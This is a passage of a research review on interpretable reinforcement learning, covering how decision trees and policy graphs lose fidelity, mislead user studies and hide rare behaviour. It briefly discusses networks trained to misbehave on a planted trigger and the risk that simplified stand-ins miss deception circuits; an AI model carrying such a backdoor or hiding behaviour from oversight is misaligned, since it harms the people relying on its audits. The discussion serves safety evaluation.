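*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* reports how much is lost through simplification for ten combinations of network and task. Each network was first converted into a decision tree with at most 1,024 leaves. The table shows six of the ten combinations.

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −101 | −102 |
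| Pole balancing | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Moon landing, continuous thrust | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The conversion barely lowered returns on the simple tasks, but it lowered them by 44% on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d, before any pruning. The Walker2d tree's returns also varied more between runs, with a spread of 1,061 points compared with 401 for the network.

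The study suggests that the limit on leaves is probably the cause. HalfCheetah and Walker2d each have six motors, and a leaf can output only one fixed combination of forces. If each motor needed four levels of force, there would already be 4,096 combinations. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree, with almost 4,900 leaves, achieved 96% of its network's return. However, that network scored only 4,189, less than the 1,024-leaf tree in this study, and a better gait may be harder to copy.

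Whether such a tree still solves the task depends on the threshold used. For Walker2d, the threshold is 1,500 points in the pruning study and 2,000 in the work of Kohler and colleagues, so a score of 1,815 meets only the first.

The study then shrinks the trees. Its most successful method counts how often the tree uses each node, removes a batch of the least-used ones, and runs the smaller tree to measure its return. If the return falls too far, the method restores the batch and tries each half separately, because some rarely used nodes turn out to be crucial. "Too far" is relative to the previous tree, with an absolute floor, so a series of small losses can add up to a large one. These are some of the steps for moon landing with continuous thrust:

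| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 51.9% |
| 33 | 194.1 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 63.9% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The return does not fall steadily as the tree gets smaller. The tree with 32 leaves did much better than the one with 121, and it passes the usual threshold of 200 for this task. Removing one more leaf lowered the return by 38 points. Individual runs varied by 90 to 160 points around these averages, so small differences between neighbouring rows are weak evidence, and choosing the best row after seeing the results will tend to overstate the tree's performance. Kohler and colleagues guard against this by running their chosen policies again on 100 new episodes.

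In most of the other tasks, the return declined slowly as leaves were pruned and then dropped sharply. In a few cases it rose for a while, possibly because pruning removed branches that overfit the training data.

### When is a tree too large to read?

Nobody has established how many leaves a tree can have before people can no longer follow it. Rudin cites a finding from psychology that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. The pruned pole-balancing tree, with six leaves and five tests, is within that limit. A tree with 32 leaves has 31 tests, which fit on a page but are probably too many for a reader to keep in mind at once.

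A reader can still follow a single decision through a much larger tree. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, each action depends on only ten of the 1,023 tests. After rewriting every policy as plain step-by-step code, Kohler and colleagues therefore measure the time needed to compute one action separately from the size of the whole program. Trees did well on time, but the programs for small neural networks were sometimes smaller.

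Farooq and Iqbal describe their trees, which have about 1,800 tests each, as an interpretable audit trail. This is reasonable for finding out why a drone turned left at a particular moment. But the trees are too large for working out what a drone will do in general, because that requires considering every branch. Counting leaves also ignores what the tests contain. As noted in the pruning study, a larger tree with clear attributes may be more readable than a smaller one with obscure attributes.

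Part of the trade-off between simplicity and performance comes from the form of the tree. An ordinary tree tests one measurement at a time, so it has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. ORCAID allows tests on weighted sums of measurements and puts a linear formula in each leaf. On Mountain Car, it performed as well as the network with two rules containing 16 numbers and conditions in total. Across the nine tasks, its models earned at least as much reward as ordinary trees, and they were much smaller in every task except HalfCheetah.

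A test such as "0.4 × position + 0.7 × speed is at most 0.3" is harder to understand than "position is at most 0.4", though. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found ordinary trees easier to understand than ones with slanted tests like the first. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had language models judge readability and left a human study for later, so their result is firmer on the smaller count of numbers than on readability.

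### Simplified models in unfamiliar situations

All the figures so far come from conditions like those in which researchers built the abstractions. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests simplified models under different conditions. It covers small language models, not policies, but one of its simplifications clusters a network's internal states, as some methods for extracting state machines do.

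Their main task was a Dyck language, which consists of correctly nested brackets such as "([])". They trained two-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. Each network had to predict which closing bracket comes next when the matching opening bracket is at least ten positions back. It does this using attention, which compares lists of numbers to determine which earlier symbols matter.

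Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention by compressing the lists to a few dimensions, replacing each list with the centre of its cluster, or making the network attend only to the highest-scoring symbol. They then tested each simplified network on four kinds of sequence: bracket patterns seen in training but with different bracket types, new short patterns, new long patterns, and more deeply nested patterns.

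With the lists compressed to four dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect. Clustering had the same weakness, so someone who studied either simplified version would have underestimated what the network could do.

This seems to happen because compression keeps the strongest signals. The network's internal numbers differ clearly between odd and even nesting depths, which is often enough for familiar sequences. Finding the right bracket in harder sequences takes finer distinctions, which compression lost. For example, an eight-dimensional version failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

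Attending to a single symbol had the opposite effect. This version matched the original except on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified network did slightly better. A reader relying on the simplified version would have overestimated the original. The rule "look only at the best match" happens to suit brackets, and Friedman and colleagues derived the other two simplifications from training data, but not this one.

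They repeated the compression test on larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. The networks were trained on Java functions, then tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go as well. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on the new languages, especially in tasks that require precision, such as repeating a name from earlier in the function. Compressing one attention component reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the new languages. The match was no noticeably worse on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

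These experiments changed one component at a time in small networks, so they don't show how large the gap would be for a policy. But the risk is the same, because a tree's tests and a graph's nodes also come from recorded states. For example, Danesh and colleagues' minimal machine for moon landing lost return when new starting positions led to situations its table didn't cover.

In a later test, *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) trained networks to predict house prices using only the middle 80% of homes by income, then fitted a linear formula to each network's predictions. Fidelity, the share of the variation in the network's output that the formula reproduces, was about 0.65 in the middle range and 0.29 for the lowest-income tenth. It stayed at about 0.65 for the highest-income tenth, so it did not reveal that the network had become unreliable there. The network's error had grown from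 0.52 to 0.93, and the formula now predicted real prices better than the network did.

Eshbaugh also found that copying a network can produce a worse simple model than fitting one directly to the data. On medical insurance costs, a linear formula fitted to the network had a fidelity of 0.92 but explained only 67% of the variation in real costs. One fitted directly to the data explained 78%, and the network itself explained 87%.

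Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that using fidelity as evidence about reasoning assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Rudin's re-arrest example showed how this assumption can fail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, explains that this matters for safety because researchers might look for circuits linked to deception in a simplified stand-in, find none, and wrongly conclude that the original model has none.

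Jacovi and Goldberg, like Rudin, do not expect any explanation to be faithful everywhere. They propose grading faithfulness on a scale, for example separately for each region of the input. For the delivery robot, one could report 99.9% fidelity in empty corridors and 80% near people instead of a single average of 99%. A reader would then know which branches of the tree to rely on.

### Must a readable model perform worse?

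Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Three if-then rules about age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, over half of the forms will contain an error.

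She also argues that readability can raise accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, whereas interpreting the results exposed faults in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these brought significant improvements.

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that simplicity need not reduce performance in one family of sequential decision tasks. For mazes with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions, they show that some optimal policy is a decision tree with a depth of order log k + 2ᵈ. In two dimensions, they extend the edges of every obstacle into lines, which divide the maze into rectangles. A shortest path can always go through a corner of the current rectangle, so the tree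 only has to find the rectangle and compare the routes through its corners.

A tree's depth can make it look more readable than it is, though. With 100 obstacles, there can be 201 lines in each direction. Eight tests per direction are enough to find the rectangle, but this construction gives each of the roughly 40,000 rectangles its own branch. Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues never check whether such trees are interpretable.

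The experiments with trained policies don't fully support either side. Kohler and colleagues found fairly simple policies that solve Pong, where some simplicity even seemed necessary for success. None of their simple policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game whose state consists of 180 numbers, compared with 20 for Pong, but a good readable policy for Seaquest may still exist. Mansour and colleagues likewise say that how much must be given up for interpretability is unknown for Go, chess and Atari games in general, because there may be a readable policy that nobody has found.

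Another claim for readable policies is that they cope better with new situations. Earlier researchers had found that, in a car-racing simulator, a short program drove safely on unfamiliar tracks while neural networks crashed. But the program also drove more slowly, taking 61 seconds for a lap of the training track against 54 for the networks. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) revisited this experiment, halving the reward for speed and training 30 new networks. Only 13 learned to finish the training track, taking 77 seconds a lap. Of those 13, 76% completed one unfamiliar track and 69% completed another.

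In tests on grid puzzles, researchers gave a network the same limited view of its surroundings as the programs, plus its own last action. The network fully solved four of five puzzles on a much larger grid than it had trained on, while the programs fully solved two. Much of the programs' apparent advantage therefore came from caution and from ignoring distractions, both of which a network can learn.

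The main argument for deploying the readable model itself is still that its fidelity to the network no longer matters. If the tree controls the robot, the path through the tree is the actual cause of the action. Rudin adds that an unreadable model with a separate explanation leaves people with two models to troubleshoot instead of one. By this standard, the Road Runner tree is a good candidate despite its 54.7% fidelity. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also suggest deploying their rules in place of the network, possibly after further training on the task.

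Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Researchers once described attention in language models this way, but later work cast doubt on that description. For a small decision tree, the doubt is more about whether the names of its tests are accurate than about its logic.

Rudin's argument is strongest where the readable model is both good and small. For moon landing, a 32-leaf tree may be worth losing a fifth of the return. For Walker2d, the 1,024-leaf tree loses more than half of the return and is still too large to read as a whole, so deploying it would bring little of the benefit Rudin has in mind. Deploying the readable model is hardly an option for a language-model agent, since the airline's six-state machine can record that the agent replied to a customer but cannot write the reply.

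## Do people understand an agent better with such an abstraction?

Leaf counts and computing times can suggest how readable a model is, but only an experiment with people can confirm it, and few researchers run one. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) checked 25 papers that claimed readability for rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. None had tested this claim on anyone but the authors.

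User studies measure how well people predict an agent's actions, describe its strategy and find its faults, and how much they trust it. With the delivery robot, one could ask people what it will do next when someone is nearby, or what it is trying to achieve. One could also show them an abstraction of a robot that drives at people in wheelchairs and see whether they notice the fault. The first three measures test understanding because the answers can be right or wrong, whereas a trust rating has no right answer and a tidy diagram may raise it even if people haven't understood the diagram.

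### Reading a policy graph

McCalmon and colleagues tested their CAPS graphs, which label clusters of states with predicates, on Mountain Car. They collected 163 answers from online workers, each of whom saw one still image of the car. Some workers had no graph, and the others had a CAPS graph, one of Topin and Veloso's graphs, or one made with a 2016 method by Tom Zahavy and colleagues. Workers with a graph first chose the node that matched the image, then learned which node was right and predicted the car's next action.

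| Graph | Answers | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports a larger difference, 80% for CAPS against 10% for the next best method. Those figures cover only the 20 slowest answers in each group, of which 16 and 2 were correct. Slower workers tended to do better with CAPS, so selecting them afterwards exaggerates its advantage, and 70% against 16% is the fairer comparison.

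Even this difference may have little to do with how CAPS groups states, because every node in the CAPS graph had a description in words and the other two graphs had none. Adding similar descriptions to those graphs would show how much of the advantage comes from the text.

The choice of task matters too. The car has three actions, so guessing should succeed about a third of the time, yet only one of the 33 people without a graph was right. They probably expected the car to accelerate towards the goal. McCalmon and colleagues chose Mountain Car because its best strategy is unintuitive. The graph evidently corrected people's false expectation, and it would help less with an agent that behaves as they expect.

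*ATA* reports that its graphs raised the accuracy of users' predictions by 35.7% on average. If that is a relative increase, it would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 68%. Since the method trains the policy to be easy to summarise, some of the gain may come from the agent being simpler.

Boggess and colleagues had 20 people answer questions about how teams of agents coordinate, once with the researchers' task diagrams and once with a baseline summary. They got more answers right with the diagrams. They also rated both formats, but only after learning their scores, so the ratings partly reflect those scores.

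### Following a tree by hand

In the ReShap study, Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and asked which action it would choose in each of four states. They recorded accuracy, response time and trust, and concluded that their method preserves human comprehension. But they tested no other explanation, so the study cannot show that the tree is clearer than an alternative.

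The task was also closer to arithmetic than to understanding an agent. The tree's inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that a network extracts from the screen, and participants only had to compare them with thresholds, which did not require knowing where the ghosts were. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree first tests feature 13, so nobody could follow it using those values. The questions may belong to a different version of the tree.

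Such a study counts an answer as correct if it matches the tree's output, but the tree does not always match the network. If a reader follows the delivery robot's tree correctly 95% of the time, and the tree matches the network 90% of the time, the reader will predict the network correctly about 86% of the time. The gap may be wider in the ReShap paper, because the published trees stop at three levels for legibility, while the fidelity figures come from the full trees.

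In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), people worked out a driving policy's acceleration and lane changes by hand. They were more accurate and faster with a tree, or with the same rules written as a paragraph, than with a neural network. A network is a weak baseline for this task, since in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) some people needed over 30 minutes to compute a small network's output.

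The 2019 study also found that reading time rises with the number of operations a person must carry out. This supports Kohler and colleagues' use of computing time as a stand-in for reading effort, at least for a single decision. The study does not show how large a tree can grow before people lose track of the whole policy.

In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 online participants predicted an agent's actions from a tree, a program or one of two kinds of text. Trees led to more correct predictions than either kind of text, but participants rated the better-written text as more useful. People with little computing experience, however, predicted better with that text than with the tree. A later version of the work, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), also found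 that the format people preferred was not the one that helped them most, so asking users which format they like is a poor way to choose one.

### From the next action to the goal

Someone can know an agent's next action without knowing what the agent is trying to do. Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing lives quickly. They showed 100 participants an explanation of one agent's behaviour at a time and asked which of the four goals the agent had. None of the explanations was a tree or a policy graph.

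| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% |
| Heat map of the parts of the screen that influenced the action | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 25%. The third row matters most for policy abstraction because these participants were given what the CAPS study asked people to predict, yet they could hardly identify the goal. A high score for predicting single actions is therefore weak evidence that someone understands the strategy. A policy graph may help people more than one sentence about the next action, since it also shows what tends to follow, and the same test would work for graphs.

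### Finding a fault

None of these studies hid a defect in a trained network and asked people to find it with a tree or graph. Siu and colleagues came closest, with 62 participants and a simple game of capture the flag. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a set of rules for the blue team, written as a formula, as English text or as a decision tree. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win and, if not, whether the rules allowed a losing plan or could not be obeyed at all.

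Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants usually recognised valid rules, but when the rules allowed a defeat, they missed it more than half the time, which is the worse kind of error for a safety reviewer. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

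Neither the format nor the complexity of the rules made a significant difference, though participants tended to prefer the text. The rules were all short, at 17 to 49 symbols. Experience with formal methods helped, but the 13 participants who had it were equally confident whether their answers were right or wrong.

These rules did not come from a neural network, and judging every possible plan is harder than following one path through a tree. But a reviewer who wants to know whether a robot can ever hit someone has to judge every possible plan. Siu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, showing example runs alongside the rules or asking people to pick the valid set of rules from several.

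One agent in the Ms. Pac-Man study also resembles a planted fault, because it had learned to die as fast as possible. Even with the video clips, participants identified this goal in only 45 of 100 answers. With the heat maps, they most often answered that its goal was to eat dots.

### Confidence and trust

Some studies measure only opinions. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had 15 people trace decisions through a tree, a list of rules and a small network, but judged interpretability by their ratings. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), 19 machine-learning practitioners rated policies for Pong on qualities such as trust. Such ratings can show which policies specialists would be willing to use, but not whether they understand them.

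Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, let about 50 students explore a CAPS graph with "what if" questions. According to the abstract, 68.2% of users became more confident that they understood the agent, but the figures in the detailed results are lower, at 21 of 44 students (48%) for Mountain Car and 15 of 51 (29%) for a grid task. Almost a fifth became less confident on each task. The study had no group without a graph, so the gains may simply reflect time spent on the task.

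Confidence and accuracy were somewhat related in this study. In Mountain Car, 95% of the students whose confidence rose correctly estimated how many steps the agent would need, compared with 75% of those whose confidence fell, though the second group had only eight people.

People can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. When Towers and colleagues' participants knew only the agent's next action, their "very confident" answers were right 21% of the time and their "unconfident" ones 29%. With the video clips, accuracy mostly rose with confidence. Participants rated their understanding of these two explanations almost equally (3.5 and 3.6 out of 5), although one led to nearly twice as many correct answers. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which explains agents with altered game images, participants understood the agents' strategies better than people without explanations did,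 but they were no more satisfied and no better at judging which agents deserved trust.

### When a language model writes the explanation

A language model can turn a tree or graph into ordinary prose, which may suit readers who find diagrams difficult, but it may describe what a sensible agent would do instead of what this agent does. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Their method distils the agent's policy into a decision tree, extracts the path for the current state, and gives that path to the language model.

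They compared two kinds of agent. A "rescue" agent deals with rubble and victims as it finds them, while a "search" agent explores every room first. In some states both would make the same move for different reasons. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the right strategy in these ambiguous states, based on 20 explanations per cell.

| What GPT-4 received about the agent's behaviour | Rescue agent | Search agent |
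|---|---|---|
| Path through the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| Recorded states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Nothing | 70% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that the agent was trying to rescue people as soon as possible. The path corrected this assumption because it contained tests for unexplored rooms but none for rubble, which suggested that the agent was ignoring the rubble.

The explanations were less reliable in other ways. In ambiguous states, they identified the search agent's exact goal only 35% of the time. When the rescue agent was about to reach its current goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted the following action from its own explanation in only 40% of cases, because the path covers only the current decision. The agents also followed hand-written rules, which gave Zhang and colleagues a known right answer but are probably easier for a tree to copy than a neural network is.

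A language model that explains a tree also depends on the tree's vocabulary. Qian and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain their Ms. Pac-Man tree, and it wrote that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and two other features were below theirs. The explanation was fluent but no more informative than the tree. Gemini also wrote that the agent had recognised a situation of high certainty, but the figure behind this claim (99.7%) was the share of training examples in that leaf with the same action, which does not measure the agent's certainty.

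Zhang and colleagues also tested their explanations on 29 people, who predicted the agent's next move before and after reading one. With explanations based on the tree path, the odds of a correct prediction (right answers divided by wrong ones) were about 4 times as high as with no explanation and 14 times as high as with explanations based on recorded states. They were 18 times as high as when participants read the path itself, put into words with a fixed template. These ratios suggest that the templated path was worse than no explanation, so the prose contributed to the improvement. Participants predicted about as well with the path-based explanations as with explanations by a human expert.

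Yet they did not prefer the path-based explanations to those based on recorded states. Some said in interviews that they had noticed an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent.

Participants also marked any statements they thought were false, but their marks were not significantly related to which statements were actually false. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect statements a language model makes up. With so few participants, the estimate is too imprecise to settle this. The odds of marking an explanation that contained a false statement could have been anywhere from a quarter of the odds of marking one that didn't to ten times those odds.

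## Do these abstractions hide rare behaviour?

Even a careful reader can only find faults that the abstraction contains. If the delivery robot's tree omits the rare branch where the robot keeps driving towards a person, someone who understands the tree perfectly will conclude that the robot always waits.

Behaviour can be rare for different reasons. A policy that chooses actions partly at random can cause harm *by chance*. In an ordinary corridor, the robot's network might give "drive on" a probability of 99.999% and "reverse" 0.001%. A policy can also cause harm every time it meets a rare *situation*, such as low sun through a glass door while the battery is nearly flat. Finally, someone may have trained the network to misbehave in response to a *trigger* they can produce at will, such as a certain sticker on a parcel.

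### Behaviour that nobody records

Most abstractions start from recorded runs. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a behaviour occurs in one run in 100,000, a set of 1,000 recorded runs has only about a 1% chance of including it. If the set doesn't include it, the abstraction is built from data that lacks the behaviour. A thousand runs is a realistic number. Farooq and Iqbal fitted their drones' trees to 100,000 state–action pairs, but these came from only 1,000 episodes.

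A clean record also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a policy has probability p of colliding in each run, the chance of N runs without a collision is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives p as roughly 3/N. After 1,000 runs without a collision, a reviewer can therefore be 95% confident only that the collision rate is below 0.3%, or one run in 333. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean runs.

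*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand and fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more episodes than training took. Of 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training, 36 never fell during random testing, so the test could not rank those 36.

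Such low rates matter when many copies of a system are in use. If 1,000 robots each make 300 trips a day, a one-in-100,000 failure happens about three times a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies this reasoning to language-model agents. With more than a billion users running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

### Rare states inside common nodes

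A rare state that does appear in the recordings may still have no visible effect on the abstraction. Topin and Veloso split a group of states on a feature only if its importance, (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ × p₁), exceeds a threshold, which they set to 1 in their PrereqWorld tests. Suppose a feature is true in one state per million, and the value of those states differs from the rest by 100. The importance is then

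100 × √(0.000001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.1

This is a tenth of the threshold, so the algorithm does not split the group. With the same threshold, a feature that is true in one state in 10,000 needs a value difference of about 100 to cause a split, and a feature that is true in one state in a million needs about 1,000.

The algorithm groups states by action before it calculates importance, which keeps a rare behaviour separate only if the action itself is unusual. If the robot sounds a siren in a single recorded state, "sound siren" gets its own node. But driving on towards a person is the same action as driving on in an empty corridor, so the rare state is grouped with the other states in which the robot drives on, and the importance formula does not separate it from them.

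A value difference of 100 is also a generous assumption. A network that drives on because it has not detected the person probably predicts its usual reward, so the difference could be close to zero.

Decision trees lose rare behaviour because of their limited size. Dmitruka and Freivalds found 149 different actions in the data from their power-grid network. Their tree has at most 100 leaves, with one action each, so it omits at least 49 of those actions. Some of the missing actions may not matter much, since the labels were random draws from the network's probabilities. But someone who reads only the tree cannot tell which actions are missing or when the network would take them.

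A larger tree has a similar problem. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have about 1,800 leaves each, so an average leaf covers 56 of the 100,000 training pairs. A behaviour that occurs on one step in 10,000 contributes about ten pairs. If these fall into several different leaves, the ordinary pairs outnumber them in each one and determine its output. The fitting procedure is designed to minimise mismatches, and getting all ten wrong adds only 0.01 percentage points to the error rate. The error would not be noticeable in testing either, because the trees already disagreed with the networks on about 420 of the 20,000 test pairs, and this behaviour would add about two more.

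### Transitions deleted as noise

*Automata from Agent Traces* includes a formula for the number of runs needed to record every transition in an agent's true graph:

N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

Here r is the number of transitions, p is the probability that the rarest one appears in a given run, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing at least one transition. For the coding agent SWE-agent, the paper uses 51 transitions, a p of 1% and a δ of 5%, which means 693 runs are needed. The dataset has 2,000, but the 693 figure assumes that no transition is rarer than 1%.

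| The rarest transition appears in | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 693 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | about 69,000 |
| 1 run in 100,000 | about 693,000 |
| 1 run in 1,000,000 | about 6.9 million |

The formula treats a transition as found once it has occurred, but the extraction procedure then deletes most transitions that occurred exactly once. Suppose a transition appears in one run in 100,000, at most once per run, and someone records 100,000 runs. There is a 37% chance that it never appears and another 37% chance that it appears once and the procedure deletes it, which leaves a 26% chance that it stays in the machine. With the 1,600 SWE-agent runs that the paper used to build its machine, there would be a 1.6% chance that the transition appears and a 0.013% chance that the procedure keeps it.

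The procedure counts how many times a transition occurs, not how many runs contain it. It therefore keeps the transition for an odd step that an agent repeats twice in one run, but may drop the one for deleting a customer's account if that happens only once. The rule still makes sense because much of what is rare in agent logs is noise. For example, the 16 states that occurred only in failed SWE-agent runs all came from unusual variants in the parsing of tool output.

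Replay fitness can be high even when an abstraction is missing behaviour. On SWE-agent's logs it reached 0.99 after 240 runs, but new commands kept appearing until about run 1,200. Other behaviour is lost before anything is counted, because the paper first sorts SWE-agent's 175 raw commands into seven categories. A command that wipes a directory could end up in the same category as a routine test.

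### The Breakout machine that never pressed fire

The clearest documented case of this loss comes from Koul and colleagues. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first wall. The network had learned to do this and scored 773. The best of the four machines extracted from it scored 423. It did not press fire after the first wall was gone, and the game timed out. A full wall is worth 432 points in this version, so 423 is close to the most a player can score without continuing.

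In the published scores, the whole loss came from rounding the memory and observations to codes. Inserting the small networks that do this rounding initially cut the score from 773 to 32, and fine-tuning brought it back up to 423. The machine that Koul and colleagues then extracted had 1,898 states and also scored 423, and the score stayed the same when minimisation reduced the machine to eight states.

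The small networks probably reconstruct rare screens poorly because training minimises their average error. Suppose one recorded screen in 2,000 shows a cleared board and has ten times the usual error. This raises the average error by less than 0.5%, so correcting it would barely lower the average. Fine-tuning has the same weakness because it also averages over recorded steps.

They had tried to make the recordings more varied. In each training episode, the network played normally for a random number of steps, then chose actions at random 30% of the time. This produces unusual screens, but probably few cleared boards, because a player who often moves at random tends to lose the ball.

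The fault would hardly have lowered the machine's fidelity, because on the network's own path the machine might go wrong only at the few steps, out of thousands, where the network presses fire. Koul and colleagues noticed the fault because it cut the score by almost half. A rare behaviour that did not affect the score would have given them no reason to investigate. The averaging that removed a useful habit from the Breakout machine could also remove a harmful one. Koul and colleagues do not identify the situations behind the lower scores in Space Invaders.

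### Giving critical states more weight

Koul and colleagues called for training methods that capture rare but critical states. For decision trees, VIPER already does something like this by sampling states in proportion to the return that the worst action would lose. Suppose a critical state makes up 0.01% of the data and has a weight of 200, while all other states have a weight of 1. Its share of the training sample becomes

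(0.0001 × 200) ÷ (0.0001 × 200 + 0.9999 × 1) ≈ 2%

The state now supplies one training example in 50 instead of one in 10,000, which is often enough for a branch of its own.

However, Bastani and colleagues draw this sample from states they have already collected, so weighting cannot add a state that never occurred. If a critical state occurred only once, the sample will contain many copies of that one example, which give little information about similar states.

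The weights also come from the network's estimates of reward, so harm that doesn't reduce the reward gets no extra weight. Suppose the delivery robot's reward covers deliveries and collisions but not privacy. Driving into a room where a doctor is examining a patient then has the same value as driving into an empty room, so VIPER will not sample the first case more often.

One alternative is to define danger independently of the neural network. Dmitruka and Freivalds did this by recording only states in which a power line was heavily loaded. The controller becomes active at a load of about 90%, so they set their threshold at 85% to include the states leading up to danger.

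*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model of the environment to calculate the risk in every state over a fixed number of steps. It sorts the states into risk categories, from safe to unsafe, and fits a decision tree that reproduces this classification exactly. Rare states count as much as common ones because the method goes through every state in the model instead of sampling. But someone has to supply the model and specify which outcomes are unsafe. The tree also only describes which states are risky, not what a particular network does in them.

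### Searching for failures

Testers can also search for rare situations instead of waiting for them. Uesato and colleagues observe that earlier, weaker versions of an agent fail more often, and often in related ways. They record the starting conditions and outcomes of episodes throughout training, then train a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. To test the final agent, they draw a batch of possible starts, run the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat this until the agent fails.

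| Median number of episodes before the first failure | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car hits a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid falls | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, this reduced the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Repeating the starts that had caused failures during training took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. For one of the five humanoid agents, this method found no failures, probably because the agent had learned to handle those starts.

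One could add the failures to the recordings before building an abstraction. This is straightforward for a tree, but a policy graph or Markov chain also contains probabilities, and the added failures would make failure look more likely than it is. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each run by its probability in normal use divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose low sun affects one of the delivery robot's trips in 100,000, and the robot hits the glass door on half of those trips. The true collision rate is one in 200,000. A tester who simulates low sun on 50 of 100 trips sees about 25 collisions. Low sun is 50,000 times as common in the test as in reality, so the tester counts each collision as 1/50,000 of a collision. This gives an estimated rate of 25 ÷ 50,000 ÷ 100, which equals the true rate of one in 200,000.

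With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The method works less well if the final agent fails in ways that the weaker agents did not. It also requires failure to be clearly defined, for example as a fall.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) fits decision trees to the failures it finds, so the trees describe when the agent fails rather than its general behaviour. For balancing a pole on a cart, their rules had a median precision of 98.75% and a median recall of 98.90%, so almost all the episodes they marked as faulty were faulty, and they missed very few faults.

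These figures come from data with equal numbers of faulty and normal episodes, so they imply that the rules wrongly mark about 1.25% of normal episodes as faulty. If only one episode in 10,000 were faulty, the rules would give about 99 correct warnings and 12,500 false ones in a million episodes. The rules can still describe the faults well, but they would predict them poorly in normal use.

### Estimating rare events in language models

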